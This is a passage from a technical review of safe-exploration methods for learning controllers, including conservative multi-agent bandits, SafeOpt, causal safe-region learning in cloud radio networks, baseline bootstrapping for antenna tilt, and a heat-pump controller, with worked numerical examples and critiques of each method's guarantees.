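The two trial plans do the same total harm to the neighbour, but learning takes eight times as long under the hourly limit because that limit rules out the hours at 60. Smaller trials may be impossible with an antenna that moves only in whole degrees.

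### Sharing the cost among many agents

Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, extend the limit on every round to a network of *N* agents. In each episode, a coordinator picks one agent at random to choose an action, which all the agents carry out. They then exchange messages with their immediate neighbours until each has a good estimate of the average reward. The expected average reward must stay above a fixed share of the baseline's.

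Until the agents have enough data, they use a mixture of the baseline action and a small random change, much like the eighth-size trial. Later they choose the most promising action among those that meet the limit even on a pessimistic estimate. With high probability, the regret after *T* rounds is

$$\tilde O\big(d\,(1+q)\,\sqrt{T/N}\,\big)\qquad\text{with}\qquad q=\frac{\ln(NT)}{\sqrt{\ln(1/|\lambda_2|)}}$$

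Here *d* is the number of features that describe an action, *q* is the overhead of exchanging messages, and |λ₂| is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller for better-connected networks. Õ means the formula leaves out constants and some logarithms. Because regret grows with √*T*, a run four times as long has about twice the regret, so the average regret per round keeps falling.

Over long runs, safety adds little regret, as Afsharrad and colleagues conclude, because the cautious episodes contribute only a lower-order term. But that term depends strongly on the safety limit. Halving α, the share of the baseline reward that the network may lose, raises their bound on the number of cautious episodes by a factor of roughly four or more. In their simulations with 100 agents, stricter limits also led to higher regret.

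The benefit of adding agents is less certain than the 1/√*N* rule alone would imply. The margin for error in the full theorem has three terms. Two of them don't shrink as the network grows, and at the settings in the experiments they make up more than 98 per cent of the margin. The measured error in the learned parameters fell by two thirds between one agent and ten, but by only 7 per cent between 100 and 1,000, where the 1/√*N* rule would give a fall of 68 per cent.

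The limit protects the agents' average reward, so with α = 0.05 and 100 agents that earn equal baseline rewards, five of them could lose all their reward without breaching it. The agents also repeat each action while they exchange messages, so a harmful trial lasts longer in a poorly connected network, where |λ₂| is closer to 1. In the hundredth episode of a 100-agent network, an action lasts ten rounds if |λ₂| is 0.5, but 71 rounds if it is 0.99.

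### Expanding from known safe settings

The methods for linear bandits assume that effects are proportional to the action, so the controller can predict the effect of a large change from a small one near the baseline. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that makes the weaker assumption that similar settings have similar effects. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an error range for every setting, with narrower ranges near settings the controller has already tried.

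SafeOpt starts from a few settings that engineers know to be safe. After each measurement, it updates the error ranges and works out how far from the known settings the limit must still hold, given the fastest change the engineers consider possible. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) describes the two groups of safe settings that SafeOpt considers next. *Maximisers* might be the best setting, and *expanders* might show that further settings are safe. SafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting in either group and repeats the process.

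As an example, suppose a controller adjusts the speed of a pump that shares a steel frame with a compressor. The compressor's vibration must stay below 5 mm/s, measurements are accurate to 0.5 mm/s, and the engineers assume that vibration changes by at most 0.2 mm/s for each percentage point of pump speed:

1. At 40 per cent speed, the compressor vibrates at 2 mm/s, so the true value is at most 2.5. The remaining 2.5 mm/s covers a change of 12.5 points, and SafeOpt approves speeds up to 52.5 per cent.
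2. It tries 50 per cent and measures 3 mm/s. The same calculation now approves speeds up to 57.5 per cent.
3. Further trials move closer to 60 per cent, where vibration reaches the limit.

Now suppose the frame resonates between 60 and 70 per cent, and the pump runs most efficiently at 80 per cent, where vibration is back to 3 mm/s. SafeOpt will never try 80 per cent. It could approve 80 per cent from measurements at 59 per cent only if vibration at 59 per cent were at most 0.8 mm/s, but it is 4.8 mm/s. Repeated measurements would only make that estimate more precise.

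Sui and colleagues guarantee convergence only to the best setting reachable under the safety limits, which can be worse than the best safe setting. In the regret formula, the difference between the two is the permanent loss *r*\* − *r̂*. If the plant has records of safe operation at 80 per cent, the engineers can include that speed in the initial set, and SafeOpt can then expand the set from both sides of the resonance. The pump would still have to pass through the resonance quickly enough to do no harm.

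The guarantee also depends on the assumed rate of change. If vibration actually rises by 0.5 mm/s per point above 50 per cent, SafeOpt will still approve 57 per cent after step 2, and the compressor will vibrate at 6.5 mm/s. The faster rise can't be detected from the measurement at 50 per cent. Assuming a rate of 0.5 from the start would prevent this, but SafeOpt would then approve only 5 more points of speed in the first step, not 12.5.

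*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* calls this assumed rate an additional critical parameter and proposes a method that uses the Gaussian process alone. Engineers then have one less number to guess, but the Gaussian process still includes an assumption about how smoothly effects vary.

For neighbours, which quantity is protected matters as much as the smoothness. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) explains that the original SafeOpt sets a single threshold on the quantity it maximises, while later versions allow several separate limits. An operator needs one of the later versions, with a limit for each neighbour.

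### Learning a radio network's safe region

*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) applies a similar approach to a mobile network whose signal processing runs on shared cloud servers. Its method, COL, aims to find all the settings that meet the operator's requirements. Other controllers can then use this set of settings as a limit.

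COL starts from a *causal graph*, a map of which quantities directly influence which others, instead of a list of safe settings. For their test network, the graph has 220 variables and 367 links. Hammar and colleagues first collected 168 hours of measurements and used the graph to estimate what would happen if someone changed a setting. COL then tries new settings, choosing those with the greatest uncertainty per unit of cost among the ones that satisfy

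$$m(u)-\kappa(u)\ge\delta$$

Here *m*(*u*) is the estimated probability that setting *u* meets the requirements, κ(*u*) is a margin that grows with the uncertainty, and δ is the required probability. With δ = 0.8, a setting with an estimate of 0.95 passes if the margin is 0.1 but not if it is 0.2.

The guarantee is weaker than the term "safe region" suggests. In the main tests, a setting counted as safe if it met the requirements at least 80 per cent of the time, and the estimated region had at least a 70 per cent chance of being correct. Together these ensure only a 56 per cent chance that a trial meets the requirements. Hammar and colleagues write that raising the 70 per cent to 100 would prevent unsafe trials altogether, though it might slow learning. In their formula, however, this would make the margin infinite, so no uncertain setting would qualify and the controller would learn nothing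 from new trials.

One test used four base stations, with software in place of the radio links. When the load on two overlapping cells differed by more than a threshold, the busier cell handed a phone to the other. COL had to find thresholds that kept the variation in packet delay below 3.75 milliseconds at all four stations, so the limit applied to both cells in each handover. COL needed about a tenth as many samples as a version without the initial causal estimates.

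During the 168 hours of monitoring, the researchers had already varied the threshold across its whole range. The count of unsafe trials began afterwards and excludes any harm from those settings, so this tenfold gain does not show how many unsafe trials a live network would avoid. In another test, on allocating processor capacity, the monitoring covered only 0.6 to 1.0 cores out of a possible 0.3 to 3. The causal estimates made little difference there, and COL needed several unsafe trials to learn the rest of the region.

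In a simpler simulation, COL made about six unsafe trials before it converged, compared with more than 60,000 for each of two standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Those algorithms look for one good policy and do not try to map the safe region, as COL does. When the load changed over time, COL's unsafe trials rose to about 20 and the region it found was a quarter as large. The proof assumes that the effects of settings do not change, so an operator would have to repeat part of the learning whenever those effects changed.

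### Learning before the live trials

A controller can run more than 60,000 unsafe trials in a simulator without harming anyone, though that many would be unacceptable on a live network. Simulated trials are also faster. Hammar and colleagues estimate that the same number would take over 250 hours even on their testbed, at 15 seconds each. Pre-training in a simulator lets the controller discard most poor settings before it reaches real equipment, as Ericsson's tilt controller did before its live trial in Málaga.

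A simulator can also supply the lower estimate that an hourly limit requires. In the earlier example, suppose it predicts that the neighbour will earn 98 during the trial. If its predictions have been within 2 of the measured earnings at settings already in use, the lower estimate is 96 and the operator can run the trial. If they have been wrong by up to 5, the lower estimate is 93 and the ban remains. But the simulator may be less accurate at a new setting than at familiar ones, especially if it omits a link to the neighbour, so the first live trial should still be small.

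Records of the baseline controller are another source of data. They reflect every coupling in the real system, but only for actions the baseline took. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses *baseline bootstrapping* to learn from such records without new trials. If the baseline took an action fewer than *N*∧ times in a given state, the learned policy must keep the baseline's probability for that action in that state. The policy gives the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.

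For example, suppose the records contain 1,000 visits to one state. The baseline left the tilt unchanged 900 times, tilted up 80 times and tilted down 20 times, and tilting up has the highest estimated value:

| Minimum count *N*∧ | Actions with enough data | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All three | Always tilts up |
| 50 | No change, up | Tilts up 98% of the time and down 2% |
| 100 | No change | Same as the baseline |

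A minimum of 10 observations lets the policy use estimates based on as few as 10, while a minimum of 100 rules out an improvement supported by 80. Whatever the minimum, the policy cannot find a good action that the baseline never took, because the records contain no evidence about it.

Tilt, coverage, capacity and quality all vary continuously, so the same state hardly ever occurs twice. The paper therefore replaces the count with a *pseudo-count*, which it prints as

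$$\tilde N(s,a)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\lVert s-s_i\rVert$$

This formula adds up the distances between the current state *s* and the recorded states *s*ᵢ in which the baseline took the same action, so less similar records count for more, which is the opposite of what the method needs. A hundred records from exactly the current state give a pseudo-count of 0, while a hundred at a distance of 1 give 100. With a minimum of 50, the policy would have to follow the baseline in the first case and could depart from it in the second, even though the data in the first case are more relevant. A suitable weight would fall with distance, for example exp(−‖*s* − *s*ᵢ‖/*b*) with a chosen width *b*. The formula may be a misprint, but anyone who reuses the method would need to correct it first.

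In simulations with 21 cells, the learned policy closed 87 per cent of the gap in mean reward between a rule-based baseline and the best policy the researchers found. The worst cell also improved, which suggests that the gain did not come at the expense of one neighbour. But the dataset size and the minimum count were both 100. If the dataset size refers to individual records, ordinary counting would let the policy depart from the baseline on an action only if all 100 records showed the same state and action, so the policy should have stayed almost identical to the baseline. It may have changed more because the trained controller, as the paper describes it, gives every action some probability according to its estimated value and does not enforce the baseline's probabilities. The results are therefore better evidence that baseline data are useful than that the minimum count keeps the policy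 safe.

The minimum count strongly affected the results when the rule-based controller supplied the data, particularly for the worst cell. When the data came from a partly trained, more random baseline, the learned policy did better than that baseline at every minimum tested. The researchers suggest that the baseline's more varied data may explain this.

### What a guarantee of no violations assumes

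In theory, a controller can stay within a limit in every round and still learn efficiently. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis derived the first sub-linear regret bounds for Gaussian process models with such a limit in *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020). A sub-linear bound means that the average loss per round approaches zero.

Like SOOPER, the algorithm tested on a race car, these methods need a safe starting point and a model with correct error ranges. For linear bandits, the model is correct only if effects are proportional to actions. A straight line fitted to the pump's vibration between 40 and 55 per cent speed would predict that vibration keeps rising steadily with speed, so the controller would not reach the safe speed of 80 per cent even with this stronger assumption.

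A guarantee of "no violations" usually covers only *expected* harm and holds only with high probability. For Conservative UCB, that probability applies to the entire run, which is stronger than a separate guarantee for each trial. But if the neighbour's hourly earnings are normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, they will fall below 95 in about 31 per cent of hours even under the baseline controller, so no learning algorithm could guarantee actual earnings of at least 95 in every hour.

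A limit on total reward is easier to meet because random variation partly averages out. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies its limit to the rewards the learner actually receives, which is closer to what a neighbour experiences. To simplify the analysis, it assumes the baseline's reward is known and constant. Few neighbouring components perform that steadily, so an operator would have to predict the baseline for each hour and add a margin for prediction errors.

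### When a limit saves time

Safety does not always slow learning. *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025) reports tests of a learning controller for the heat pump that cools an electric vehicle's cabin. The controller chose a target for *subcooling*, which is how far the refrigerant cools below its condensing temperature. An expansion valve then held the subcooling at that target. The neighbour to protect is the compressor, which has its own controller. A higher subcooling target can raise the pressure at the compressor, and that pressure must stay below 21 bar.

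The controller began at 15 °C of subcooling, which the engineers knew to be safe. It chose settings that had uncertain results and might be better than the best one so far. When it moved towards the pressure limit, it reduced its steps:

$$\text{step in °C}=\frac{30}{B}$$

where *B* is a barrier value that rises steeply as the pressure approaches the limit. The search stopped when *B* reached 170, where the next step would have been less than 0.2 degrees. This corresponds to a pressure of 20 bar, so the controller kept a margin of 1 bar.

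| Exploration method in simulation | Experiments | Time | Stayed within the safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited steps (Garg and colleagues) | 18 | 1.50 hours | Yes |
| Random | 25 | 2.08 hours | No |
| Most uncertain setting first | 22 | 1.83 hours | No |

The limited search therefore took 28 per cent less time than the random one and 18 per cent less than the one that chose the most uncertain setting. It stopped at 23.7 °C, just short of the best setting of 24 °C, because that setting was inside the 1-bar margin. Stopping there lowered performance by only 0.1 per cent.

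The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, because the methods searched different ranges. The two alternatives could choose any setting from 3 to 40 °C, but settings of 25 °C and above broke the pressure limit, so about 40 per cent of their range was unsafe. They ran experiments in that part of the range too. Giving all three methods the same safe range would show how much of the saving came from how the controller chose its settings. The result also comes from a single simulated operating condition.

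Garg and colleagues also ran the method on a real vehicle in a climate chamber, under two pressure limits. It met the limit in both tests and came within 2 per cent of the best performance. However, the best setting was 14.4 °C both times, well away from the pressure limit, so the tests could not show how much a limit hinders learning when the best setting lies close to it.

The limit saved time in the simulation because it excluded settings that were both unsafe and no better. The method assumes that pressure only rises or only falls as the setting changes, so it does not search for a second safe range beyond the boundary. That assumption was reasonable for the heat pump. On the pump with the resonating frame, a search with the same rule would stop below 60 per cent speed and never reach the efficient setting at 80 per cent.
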